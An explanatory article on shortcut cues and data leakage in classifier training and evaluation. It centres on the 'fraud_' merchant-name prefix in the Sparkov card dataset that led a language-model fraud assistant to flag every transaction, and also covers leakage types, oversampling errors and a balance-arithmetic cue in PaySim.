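# Shortcut cues in labelled data: how to find and remove them before training or evaluating a classifier

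## What a shortcut cue is

A shortcut cue is a part of the input that affects a classifier's prediction for a reason unrelated to the task. It may be a word, a column in a table, a line of text that software adds, or a mark in the corner of an image. Shortcut cues can make a classifier look much better than it will be in use, or can simply make it wrong. Standard testing often misses them.

### Labels, fields and scores

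A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. The label is the answer it should give, such as "fraud" or "legitimate" for a card transaction. A labelled dataset consists of past cases and their labels. Each case has fields, such as a transaction's amount, time and merchant name. A field is a column in a table or a named part of a text record, such as the subject line of an email.

Most classifiers learn their rules from data. An engineer splits the labelled cases, usually at random, into a training set and a test set. The classifier learns from the training set, and the engineer uses the test set to score its predictions on cases not used in training. A pretrained language model can skip the training step because it has already learned from a huge body of text. A user can describe the task in a prompt, perhaps with a few labelled examples, and ask for a label. The cases that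 either kind of classifier labels in use are the deployment data.

The base rate is the share of cases that carry a given label. In Sparkov, a synthetic card dataset common in fraud research, it is about 0.52% for fraud, according to *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026). Figures this low make some scores misleading, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 transactions, of which 20 are fraudulent. A confusion matrix sets its predictions against the truth:

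| | Predicted fraud | Predicted legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Actually fraud | 12 | 8 |
| Actually legitimate | 18 | 962 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, which here is (12 + 962) / 1,000, or 97.4%. Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are fraud, 12 of 30, or 40%. Recall is the share of frauds that the classifier flags, 12 of 20, or 60%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.48. A program that called every transaction legitimate would have 98% accuracy, higher than this classifier, but catch no fraud. One that called every transaction fraudulent would have perfect recall but only 2% precision, which is the base rate of fraud.

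All of these scores depend on where the engineer sets the threshold for raising an alarm. Average precision avoids that choice by lowering the threshold step by step and averaging the precision at each step, weighted by the recall gained there: AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ, where Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall at step n. *Threshold-free metrics*, a chapter of the online Fraud Detection Handbook, gives an example with ten transactions. Two are frauds, which the model scores at 0.9 and 0.35, and two legitimate transactions fall between them at 0.45 and 0.4. The model catches the first fraud at a precision of 1 and the second at a precision of 0.5, because by then four transactions have raised an alarm. Each fraud adds half of the recall, so the average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.2, again the base rate.

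### Where the term comes from

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave one name to failures that researchers had previously described as dataset bias, learning under covariate shift, and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioners. Animal psychologists called the problem unintended cue learning. In one case the paper recounts, rats seemed to tell maze walls apart by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but they were actually smelling the paint.

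Geirhos and colleagues' central example is a toy problem in which a neural network learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars are at the top right or bottom left and the moons are at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but when the shapes appear in other positions its accuracy falls to chance, because it learned location and ignored shape. Geirhos and colleagues use this example to sort decision rules by which data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new data of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both but fails when the data change in some systematic way, while the intended rule keeps working.

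Shortcut cues still have no agreed formal definition. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) find three in use: a feature that works on familiar data but fails under a shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes can upset. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a version of the shift-based definition that is precise enough to be useful. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part gives, but in deployment it adds none. A model that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut.

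These definitions suit a classifier that learned its rules from the dataset. They fit less well when a language model that never trained on the dataset makes a mistake because of a word that doesn't predict the label there. To cover that case, we need to start from the cue's effect on the prediction, as the definition at the start of this section does, and then distinguish two ways that effect can arise.

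### Statistical and semantic cues

A statistical cue is a feature that is associated with the label in the dataset and that a model can learn during training. For example, a company might train a classifier to sort support emails into "urgent" and "routine". If most urgent emails in its archive came through a telephone hotline whose software adds the line "Sent via HL2", the classifier learns to treat that line as a sign of urgency. It would learn the same from any other string with the same association. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which BERT, a widely used language model, beat chance on a dataset of written arguments by detecting the word "not".

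*UNMASK* (2026), which concerns text classifiers, treats an attribute A as suspect when P(label | A) differs from P(label). Every useful field also meets this condition, and a trained model may rely on only some of the attributes that meet it. These attributes are therefore only candidates, and someone still has to judge whether each one is illegitimate and whether the model uses it.

A semantic cue works through its meaning. Suppose a pretrained language model is sorting café reviews into positive and negative, and one of the cafés is called The Bitter End. Its reviews are as favourable as those of other cafés, so the name doesn't predict the label. The model may still lean towards "negative" when a lukewarm review mentions the name, because "bitter" often appears alongside disappointment in the text it was trained on. Counting how often each word appears with each label would not reveal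 this. *FAA Framework* (2025) reports removing the word "fraud" from all merchant names before a language model processed them, for the same reason. A word can be both kinds of cue at once, as "bitter" would be if The Bitter End also had worse reviews than other cafés.

Hila Gonen and colleagues documented the general effect in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024). When told that a man likes yellow and asked for his job, GPT-4o answered that he drives a school bus. They named the effect "semantic leakage", though it has little to do with leakage in the data science sense. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested whether the word has to describe the person. They gave nine models sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. Concepts with a female stereotype raised the share of "female" answers from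 14.2% to 34.8%. Eight of the nine were open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far behind current models, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

Newer models still respond to names. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok graded strategies for defending a computer network, and a suggestive label often raised a weak strategy's grade above the best one's. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that names can also help models predict numbers from scientific tables. Five language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were given example rows with and without column names. The correct names raised the median R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) by 0.343 with five examples and by 0.04 with 100. When the examples could not show which of two inputs played which role, swapping the two names reversed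 the relation the models predicted.

That pattern suggests that a semantic cue has the most influence when the rest of the input leaves the answer unclear. It may also explain some of the contrary evidence. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026) tested six well-known datasets and found that hiding the column names had only weak and inconsistent effects. It is therefore unsafe to assume either way whether a suggestive name will sway a given model on a given task.

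### Leakage, confounding and memorisation

Three neighbouring problems often travel with shortcut cues, and people use the words loosely.

Leakage means that the training or test data contain information that would not be available, or would not hold, in real use. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, stress that leakage depends on the time of prediction, the population and the intended use, so no universal list of forbidden variables can define it. Leakage often comes from a field in the data, and that field is then also a shortcut cue. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat "data-leakage identifiers" as one type of shortcut feature in *Bias in the Shadows*, a study of network traffic. But leakage can also occur with no cue in any single record, for example when an engineer uses the test cases to decide which fields to keep. The Bitter End,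 by contrast, is a cue without leakage, because the café's name is available at prediction time and means the same thing then as before.

A statistical cue can arise through confounding, where a third factor influences both the field and the label, so the two are correlated though neither affects the other. The standard example, which Geirhos and colleagues retell, is a classifier that found pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. The hospital determined the token and was also associated with a particular rate of pneumonia, so the token predicted the disease. Other statistical cues need no third factor. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) lists surgical skin markings among the shortcuts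 in photographs of skin lesions. Clinicians may have made those marks because they suspected disease.

Memorisation is the hardest of the three to distinguish from a semantic cue. A language model may have seen a public dataset in pretraining and recall the answers; *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-4 could reproduce the whole of Iris and Wine, two classic teaching datasets. It also cites work that found signs of such contamination for datasets with meaningful column names or values, and work in which performance fell to near chance once those were removed. A drop like this could mean that the names had helped the model recognise the table, or that they had helped it interpret the numbers. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) similarly notes that contamination tests can mistake general knowledge of a field for exposure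 to a dataset. Ma and colleagues got around this problem by including six datasets released after all five models' training had ended. Names helped on those datasets too, so memorisation cannot fully explain the benefit.

A personal name can act as a shortcut cue. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) put the names of 995 public figures into short texts about ordinary people and asked three current models to label only what each text supported. No model gave the answer it remembered about the celebrity when the text contradicted it. But when the text didn't mention an occupation, one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, filled in the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than it did when the text used an invented name. Almost all of these labels (98.6%) were true of the celebrity, so a check against outside facts would have accepted them. The name was still a shortcut cue, because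 the task was to label only what the text supported.

### When a predictive field is legitimate

A field is a legitimate input if its value would be known at the time of prediction, its relation to the label will hold in deployment, and it is evidence the task is meant to use. A strong association with the label doesn't by itself make a field a shortcut, because fields are meant to predict the label.

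The question about timing comes from work on leakage. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) credits Kaufman and colleagues with formally defining leakage as information about the target that would not legitimately be available when the prediction is made. The other two questions resemble the signs Wang and colleagues use to identify suspect fields in network traffic: the field strongly predicts the class, its meaning is unrelated to the class, and it behaves differently in other environments.

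A merchant's past fraud rate may pass these tests, depending on how it was built and what it is for. It can be known in time if it counts only frauds already confirmed by then. Confirmation is slow, since a fraud is often discovered only when a cardholder complains, so the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation* builds a seven-day delay into the equivalent field for payment terminals. A rate that included last night's frauds would fail. The link between this rate and new fraud is less certain to hold, because criminals move on from merchants that banks have started to watch, but a bank can monitor and update it. A bank that wants to rank transactions by risk has good reason to consider where the card was used. The field would be much harder to defend if the task were to judge from the transaction's own details whether the cardholder made it.

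An investigator's closing note ("card reported stolen, customer refunded") is a shortcut cue. Investigators write it only after the case is over, so in deployment the field would be empty for each new transaction and a classifier couldn't use it as it did in the archive. The note also records the answer, which the classifier is supposed to work out from evidence.

Someone can usually look up whether a cue is available at the time of prediction, but whether it fits the purpose of the task is a matter of judgement. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. The hospital token, for example, is visible at the time of prediction, and its link to pneumonia may hold for years as long as the model stays in the same hospitals, but most doctors would still object to a diagnosis that rests on it. Someone therefore has to write down what the task is before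 anyone can say that a cue is foreign to it.

### Why a random test split misses a statistical cue

Suppose the email archive holds 500 urgent and 500 routine messages, and the hotline's line appears in 450 of the urgent ones and 50 of the routine ones. A classifier that uses only this line labels 900 of the 1,000 messages correctly. If a random fifth of the archive is set aside as a test set, it will contain on average 100 urgent messages, 90 of them with the line, and 100 routine ones, 10 of them with the line. The classifier would again score 90%, because random sampling tends to preserve the archive's proportions.

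Then the company replaces its hotline software and the line disappears. The classifier now labels every message as routine. If half the messages are urgent, accuracy falls to 50% and recall for urgent messages falls to zero, a failure the test gave no sign of.

Repeating the split does not help. Baygin and colleagues warn that a validation score can be stable and still measure the wrong thing, and repetition only makes it look more reliable. A larger archive from the same source does not help either, because it would contain the same line in the same proportions. Whether the classifier has also learned to recognise urgency, and can fall back on that, depends on the case. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for a small neural network on a simple logical task, that the spurious feature competes with the real one and inevitably dominates when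 its correlation with the label is at its maximum.

Semantic cues behave differently under the same test. The name "The Bitter End" is unrelated to the labels, so whenever it makes the model classify a favourable review as negative, that counts as an error. If the test set contains enough such reviews, the errors noticeably lower the score, but the score does not show which word caused them.

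## The case of the merchant names containing "fraud"

Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025) were building a system to investigate suspicious card payments. When they tried the underlying language model on 50 transactions, half of them fraudulent, it called all 50 fraud. They attributed this to a semantic cue, the word "fraud", which appeared in most of the merchant names in their data. After they deleted the word, the model called only eight of the 50 transactions fraud.

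### The system

The first version of the paper *FAA Framework* appeared in June 2025. It describes an assistant for bank analysts who investigate alerts from a fraud detector. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken.

The assistant starts with only a transaction number. At each step, it plans what to look for, writes and runs code that pulls records from a database, and interprets the result. If the code draws a chart, the model explains the image in response to a separate prompt. The assistant stops when it judges that further inquiry could not change its conclusion, then writes a report of the evidence. In one example, a purchase took place 500 miles from the cardholder's home. The assistant maps the past week's purchases, finds one cluster near the home and another near the suspicious purchase, and decides to examine both.

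The authors have since revised the paper and retitled it *FIA Framework*. The new version uses GPT-5 mini, a smaller model from OpenAI's next generation. It mentions the episode in only one sentence, which says the authors removed the word "fraud" from all merchant names to prevent "LLM bias". Someone who reads only this version would learn that the names posed a risk, but not that they had determined every answer.

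### The data and the prefix

The transactions came from Sparkov, a simulator that Brandon Harris wrote. Kartik Shenoy ran it for 2019 and 2020 and posted the output on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, as the *Credit Card Transactions Fraud Detection Dataset*. According to the dataset's description, the simulator starts from lists of merchants, customers and spending categories, and uses a Python library called Faker to invent details. Each customer fits a profile, such as women aged 25 to 50 in rural areas. The profile sets how many transactions the customer makes in a day and how much they tend to spend in each category.

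The dataset holds 1,852,394 transactions, of which 9,651 (0.52%) are fraudulent. It is split by date into two files. The training file has 1,296,675 transactions and 7,506 frauds (0.58%), according to *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026). The later test file has 555,719 transactions and 2,145 frauds (0.39%), according to *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*. These figures are worth recounting before using the data, because *Fraud Dataset Benchmark and Applications* (Grover, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists the training rate as 5.70%, about ten times too high.

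These five rows come from the start of a public copy of the training file. A 0 in the last column means the transaction is legitimate.

| merchant | category | amt | is_fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| fraud_Rippin, Kub and Mann | misc_net | 4.97 | 0 |
| fraud_Heller, Gutmann and Zieme | grocery_pos | 107.23 | 0 |
| fraud_Herzog Ltd | misc_pos | 4.27 | 0 |
| fraud_Lockman Ltd | grocery_pos | 71.22 | 0 |
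| fraud_Kiehn Inc | grocery_pos | 96.29 | 0 |

The first 72 rows all have a merchant name that begins with "fraud_", and all 72 transactions are legitimate. The prefix also appears in the test file. Kaggle's description does not explain the prefix.

All the merchant names probably contained the word "fraud", although Shuster and colleagues write "most". If even one transaction in 20 lacked the "fraud_" prefix, and merchants came up at random, 72 consecutive rows would all have it only about one time in 40. The prefix also seems to belong to the merchant, not the transaction. Someone has converted the data into short text records without the prefix, with frauds in one file and legitimate transactions in another. The file of frauds includes a purchase of $340.63 at Lockman Ltd, which appears as "fraud_Lockman Ltd" in the legitimate row above. Kiehn Inc is in the file of frauds too. Another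 merchant, Swaniawski, Lowe and Robel, is in both that file and its companion, *fraud detection legitimate*. Counting the distinct merchant names that do not start with "fraud_" would take one line of code and settle whether they all have the prefix.

If that count is zero, the prefix carries no information about the label. The probability of fraud given the prefix is then just the base rate:

P(fraud | prefix) = P(fraud) = 0.52%

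The prefix is then purely a semantic cue, because a model can't learn anything from a string that every row shares. It doesn't leak the label the way an investigator's closing note would. It suggests fraud in every case, which is wrong for 99.5% of them. If a few merchants turned out to lack the prefix, it could carry a little information, but only if their fraud rate differed from that of the other merchants.

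### Why a decision tree would be unaffected

A decision tree is a classifier that sorts cases by a series of simple questions, such as whether the amount is above $300. It doesn't process a merchant's name as words. Engineers usually replace each distinct name with a number before training, which is called label encoding. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, which tests simple classifiers on several datasets, label-encodes Sparkov's merchant field and ten others. Grover and colleagues note that AutoGluon, a tool that builds classifiers automatically, also label-encodes such fields.

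Suppose the software numbers the names in alphabetical order, as common tools do. Adding the same six characters to the front of every name doesn't change the order, so Herzog Ltd gets the same number with or without the prefix. The training data are identical, and so is the tree. If the engineer instead gives each merchant its own yes-or-no column, the prefix changes only the column headings, and the tree can learn equally well that fraud is more common at one merchant than at another. A simple text classifier that learns from word counts would be safe too, because a word that occurs in every record can't help to separate them.

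The code for Amazon's *fraud dataset benchmark* leaves the prefix in place. It converts the names to lower case and replaces spaces and punctuation with underscores, so the third merchant above becomes "fraud_herzog_ltd". Four automated tools still reached an AUC of 0.995 to 0.998 on the Sparkov data. (AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen fraud a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate transaction, so 0.5 is chance.) This is only weak support for the argument, because the code treats the merchant as a record identifier and the tools may not have used it as an input. The scores do show that the Sparkov data contains enough information for a classifier to separate fraud from legitimate transactions well.

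A language model reads the merchant name as words. The prompt here asks whether a transaction is fraudulent, and the name begins with "fraud", so the model could reasonably take the word for a flag set by an earlier check. A person who saw only one record might do the same, but someone who looked through a hundred would notice that every record had the word and would start ignoring it. A model that gets one record per prompt can't make that comparison.

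Researchers who use a language model to invent merchant names can guard against this problem in the prompt. In *Behavior-Grounded Semantic Enrichment for Financial Fraud Modeling and Reasoning* (2026), the prompt for generating names forbids any information related to risk or to the label.

### The scores before and after

After Shuster and colleagues deleted the word, the model's answers on the 50 transactions were as follows:

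| | Predicted fraud | Predicted legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Actually fraud | 6 | 19 |
| Actually legitimate | 2 | 23 |

The scores for the original names follow from the fact that the model called everything fraud:

| | Original names | Word deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Deleting the word "fraud" from the merchant names raised accuracy slightly and cut F1 almost in half. An engineer who chose between the two datasets by F1 would have kept the word. F1 fell while accuracy rose because F1 leaves out the legitimate transactions that a classifier correctly clears. F1 is 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives), which here is 12 / (12 + 2 + 19). The 23 transactions in the bottom right cell of the table don't enter the calculation. A program that calls everything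 fraud clears no legitimate transactions, but it still gets an F1 of about 0.67 on a balanced sample.

That advantage disappears at the natural base rate. Calling all 1,852,394 transactions fraud would catch all 9,651 frauds but raise 1,842,743 false alarms, or about 191 for each fraud. Accuracy and precision would both be 0.52%, and F1 would be 0.01.

If the model without the cue kept its rates from the small sample, catching 24% of frauds and wrongly flagging 8% of legitimate transactions, it would catch about 2,316 frauds across the whole dataset and raise about 147,400 false alarms. Its accuracy would be 91.6%, its precision 1.5% and its F1 0.03. It would now have the higher F1 of the two models, though neither would be useful to a bank. This projection is rough because the 8% comes from two errors in 25 cases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 26%. Near the top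 of that range, the model's F1 would no longer be the higher one.

The number of fraud answers is better evidence about the cue than any of these scores. It fell from 50 to eight when the word disappeared, a change far too large to attribute to chance in a sample of 50. Counting the answers requires no labels, so the count measures the word's effect directly, but it doesn't measure how well the model finds fraud.

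### Was the model guessing?

The authors took the accuracy of 0.58 as a sign that the model was answering randomly and so had not memorised the dataset. The result does rule out the worst case, in which the model remembered the labels and used them, because it would then have scored close to 100%.

Fifty cases are too few to show much more than that. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 0.44 to 0.71. The result is therefore consistent with pure chance, some real skill, or a model that remembers a minority of the cases.

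"Randomly" is also a poor description of the model's behaviour, because it answered "not fraud" 42 times out of 50. A fair coin would give a result that lopsided only about once in a million tries. Accuracy doesn't show this bias, because on a balanced sample a model that favours one answer regardless of the evidence still scores 50% on average. Six of the model's eight fraud alarms were right, which is weak evidence of skill. If its answers were unrelated to the truth, at least six of eight alarms would be right about one time in eight. Most likely, the model defaulted to "not fraud" without the cue, which is reasonable when fraud is rare and a single record is seldom enough to identify it.

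Deleting "fraud_" also complicates the argument about memory. If GPT-4o's pretraining data included the public file, the merchant's name appeared there as "fraud_Herzog Ltd", so the model might not recall the rest of the row when given only "Herzog Ltd" as the name. The original records can't be used to test for memory either, because the model gave the same answer to all of them.

The later version reports a better test. The authors hid three columns in each of 2,000 transactions, half of them fraudulent, and asked GPT-5 mini to fill them in. They did not hide columns that the model could work out from others, such as the state from the zip code. GPT-5 mini got none of the 6,000 values right. This is good evidence that GPT-5 mini cannot recite the rows, though the result doesn't transfer to GPT-4o. It also provides little evidence about whether the model memorised the labels. The label has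 only two values, so a model that guessed would often be right, and a score of zero therefore implies that the label was not among the columns the authors counted.

### What the main test leaves open

The main test in the first version ran the whole system on 250 frauds and 250 legitimate transactions, with the word already deleted, and the system reached an F1 of 0.9801. The same F1 appears in the later version, although the model is different, and that version also includes a precision of 0.976 and a recall of 0.984. On 500 balanced cases, these scores correspond to 246 frauds caught, four missed and six false alarms.

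That is much higher than the F1 of 0.36 from the small check. The system's access to other transactions may well explain the difference, since a $900 purchase at two in the morning is more suspicious when the cardholder's other purchases are small and made during the day.

The system may have been able to read the correct labels directly. It writes its own code to query a database of transactions, and the public files include a column, is_fraud, that gives the answer for every transaction. In the first version, the authors do not state that they removed this column from the database, and their description of the database and the coding agent in the later version doesn't make clear whether they did. They write that they used the true labels to assess the reports, but they could have done this whether or not the system had access to them.

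They may have removed the column routinely and not thought it worth mentioning. They are alert to leakage in other people's work. They could not reproduce very high scores from two earlier papers, and they suspect that those researchers generated artificial fraud cases before splitting the data into training and test sets. The ten errors also suggest that the system did not simply look up each answer, since it would then have made none. But it could have used the column in less obvious ways, for instance by counting other frauds on the same card, including some that the bank would not yet have confirmed.

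The high score does not seem to depend on a quirk of Sparkov's merchant names. The later version includes a second simulated dataset, IBM's CCTD, and describes only minor changes to its number formats. The system reached an F1 of 0.99 on this dataset. But if the label column was in the database, the same doubt applies to both results.

The balanced sample also makes the system look more precise than it would be in use. Six false alarms among 250 legitimate transactions is a rate of 2.4%. At that rate across the whole Sparkov dataset, the system would raise about 44,000 false alarms while catching about 9,500 frauds, and its precision would be 18% instead of 98%. The authors do not propose running it on every transaction. In the later version, they also test it on the 1,500 alerts that a conventional detector was least certain about, out of roughly half a million transactions. Using it on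 those alerts raised the share of Sparkov frauds caught from 68.0% to 74.3%.

These tests don't show how the word "fraud" would have affected the finished system, because the authors don't report running it on the original names. The system might have failed as completely as the bare model did, since the transaction under investigation would still have contained the word. But its code pulls many records at once, and a list in which every merchant name starts with "fraud_" could have led the model to discount the prefix. Deleting the word was a sensible precaution either way, and running the same 500 cases with the original names would have shown how much it helped the full system.

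## Checking where each field comes from

An audit for shortcut cues starts before anyone trains a model, because a field that leaks the label usually predicts well, and an engineer who has already seen the score has a reason to keep it. For each field, the auditor finds out who or what wrote it, when it was written relative to the label, and whether the same process will write it in deployment. The auditor gets this information from the documentation, the code that built the dataset, and the people who collected the data.

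### Three questions about every field

Checking a field's timing requires a fixed reference point, the moment of prediction. Suppose a bank must approve or decline each card payment within a second. It approves a payment made at 14:02 on 3 March, the customer complains on 12 March, and an investigator confirms the fraud on 20 March. The moment of prediction is 14:02 on 3 March, and the classifier may use only what the bank knew then. The label dates from 20 March, and anything that people or software wrote in the 17 days between may reflect the fraud.

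Many databases keep only the latest value of a field, which makes this problem hard to see. If the bank blocked the card on 12 March, an April export shows the 3 March payment with the status "blocked". The status column already existed on 3 March, but it held a different value. The auditor therefore has to check when each value last changed, as well as when the field first appeared.

Applied to a transaction record, the three questions give answers like these:

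| Field | Who or what writes it | When | What may differ in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | The account system, or whoever assembled the dataset | Usually before the payment | Blocks of numbers may stand for a branch or a batch, and new customers get new numbers |
| Timestamps | The payment terminal or the database | At the payment, or at the latest edit | A "last updated" time moves when an investigator opens the case |
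| Free text | The merchant, the customer or an investigator | At any point | Investigators' notes do not exist yet, and templates change |
| Status flags | A rule or an analyst | Often after a complaint | A live payment still has the default value |
| Balances | The bank's ledger | One before the payment, one after | The later balance does not exist while the payment awaits approval |
| File names | Whoever exported the records | Often after labelling | Exporters may sort files by label, but a live payment has no file |
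| Source | Whoever merged the data | When merging | If the frauds came from one bank and the legitimate payments from another, the source gives the label |

Even identifiers can reveal a lot about the label. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, Perlich, Melville and colleagues describe how they won a 2008 contest on detecting early breast cancer. The first of the three components they list as most important was predictive information in the patient identifier. A patient's number has no bearing on whether she has cancer, but it can show which clinic or batch her record came from, and cancer rates may differ between those. Using the number made sense in the contest, but a hospital could not rely on it for new patients.

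Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, recommend tagging each value during data collection with the targets it may legitimately help to predict. The engineer then enforces what they call a learn-predict separation, in which every training example contains only inputs that are legitimate for its own target, and nothing in the training set gives away a target in the evaluation set. Most people who clean a dataset did not collect it, so they have to reconstruct the tags. If nobody remembers who wrote a field, the auditor should write "unknown" and treat the field as suspect.

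### Types of leakage

The engineer's own code can also introduce a leak after the data arrive. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) sort leakage into eight types in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. Some of the examples below are theirs, and others are simple illustrations.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | An engineer scores the classifier on the cases it learned from |
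| Preprocessing before the split | Software fills gaps in the training data with an average that includes the test cases |
| Feature selection before the split | An engineer keeps the 20 fields that best predict the label in the whole archive, test cases included |
| Duplicates | The same transaction appears in both the training and the test set |
| Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of drugs that lower blood pressure |
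| Temporal leakage | A model trains on June's payments and forecasts May's |
| Dependence between training and test cases | Tissue images from one patient appear in both sets, but the claim is about new patients |
| Sampling bias in the test set | Researchers leave borderline cases out of a test for autism |

Only illegitimate features concern where a field came from in the ordinary sense. Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide that type further, because judging a feature takes knowledge of the particular problem. They ask researchers to say which features suit the task and to justify each choice. Sampling bias is the most debatable type, and earlier work did not count it as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because, like the other types, it comes from a spurious link between the features and the outcome and makes the score too high. They count the pneumonia classifier that recognised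 hospitals as a case of sampling bias.

These errors are common. Kapoor and Narayanan's survey found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review on the list found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers about law. Because the list consists of reviews that found problems, these totals don't give a rate for science as a whole.

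How an engineer splits the data can matter as much as any single field. In *ERP-RiskBench*, Mishra (2026) tested classifiers on a company's purchase orders, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were 0.08 to 0.12 higher with a random split than with a stricter split that kept later orders for testing and each vendor's orders together. The best model scored 0.651 on the stricter split, so the difference was large enough to mislead a buyer of the classifier.

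Anyone judging someone else's audit should ask for the code and the data. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies that predicted civil wars. Every paper in their review that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, failed to reproduce because of leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. After correction, the complex models did not meaningfully outperform logistic regression. According to the Princeton page, readers could not have caught any of these errors from the papers alone.

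### Oversampling before the split

Fraud researchers are especially prone to one preprocessing error, because fraud is so rare. To give a classifier more frauds to learn from, they often use SMOTE, a method that invents new cases by blending real ones. It takes a fraud x₁, finds a similar fraud x₂, and creates a new one at a random point between them:

x_new = x₁ + λ(x₂ − x₁), with λ between 0 and 1

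SMOTE might combine a $300 fraud at 01:00 and a $340 fraud at 03:00 to create a $320 fraud at 02:00. This does no harm if the engineer has already set the test cases aside. If the engineer splits the data afterwards, the $340 fraud may land in the test set and the $320 one in the training set. The classifier then trains on a case made partly from a test case.

Many of the invented frauds also end up in the test set. They are easy to recognise, since they lie between cases the classifier has probably seen, and they raise the base rate. If oversampling makes the classes equal, random scores reach an average precision of about 0.5, compared with about 0.0017 on the original data, where the fraud rate is 0.17%.

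Mishra deliberately made this error on a public set of 284,807 card payments with that fraud rate. The error raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision, by more than 0.15. The best model without the error scored 0.589.

The same error may explain two F1 scores on IBM's CCTD data, 0.998 and 0.990, that Shuster and colleagues could not reproduce. The best earlier method they could reproduce scored 0.792. They suspect leakage, which is a reasonable inference, but they have not demonstrated it. There may also be another problem with the 0.990, because they list it beside a precision of 0.983 and a recall of 0.981, and the F1 for a single class can't be higher than both. On Sparkov, a third published F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71 when they kept training and test data strictly apart.

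The remedy is to split the data into training and test parts before processing it. Mishra's procedure uses only the training part to determine how to fill gaps, encode categories, scale numbers and choose fields. It then oversamples that part, trains the model, and tests it on cases not used in any of these steps. Cross-validation repeats training and scoring on different portions of the data, so engineers who use it need to repeat the whole sequence for each portion.

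In *Fraud Detection System for Banking Transactions*, Batsyas and Yaduwanshi (2026) correctly applied SMOTE only to their training data, but they then chose the model's settings by cross-validation on the oversampled data. The validation folds therefore contained blends of frauds from the training folds, which may have led them to choose the wrong settings. This did not contaminate their final test set, which they had set aside earlier, but its fields had a different problem.

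### PaySim: a cue spread over three fields

Batsyas and Yaduwanshi's data came from PaySim, a simulator of mobile-money payments. Its public dataset contains 6,362,620 transactions, of which 8,213 (0.129%) are fraudulent. Each record gives the sender's and the recipient's balances before and after the transaction. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) found that the sender's two balances and the transaction amount together nearly reveal the label.

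The cue is a piece of arithmetic:

discrepancy = sender's balance before − amount − sender's balance after

In real accounts this discrepancy should be zero for any outgoing payment, but in PaySim it often isn't. Two legitimate records from a sample in Hugging Face's *fraud detection eda* show both outcomes. In one, a customer with 30,370.00 pays 11,647.08 and has 18,722.92 left, so the discrepancy is zero. In the other, a customer sends 1,551,760.63 with a balance of zero both before and after, so the discrepancy is the full amount.

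Sharma found a discrepancy of less than one currency unit in 99.45% of frauds but in only 21.3% of legitimate transactions. The second figure may be low partly because cash deposits raise the sender's balance, which would count as a mismatch if the formula always subtracts the amount. Even so, fraudsters' behaviour can't plausibly explain a gap this wide, because a bank's balances should add up for legitimate transactions too.

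About 1.35 million legitimate transactions have matching arithmetic, compared with 8,168 frauds. Only about 0.6% of matching transactions are therefore fraudulent, less than five times the base rate, so a match alone would not identify a fraud. But a classifier can combine the match with other fields. For example, fraud occurs only in transfers and cash withdrawals, so the classifier can rule out matches on merchant payments. Sharma's classifier, whose inputs included the sender's balances, reached an average precision of 0.998.

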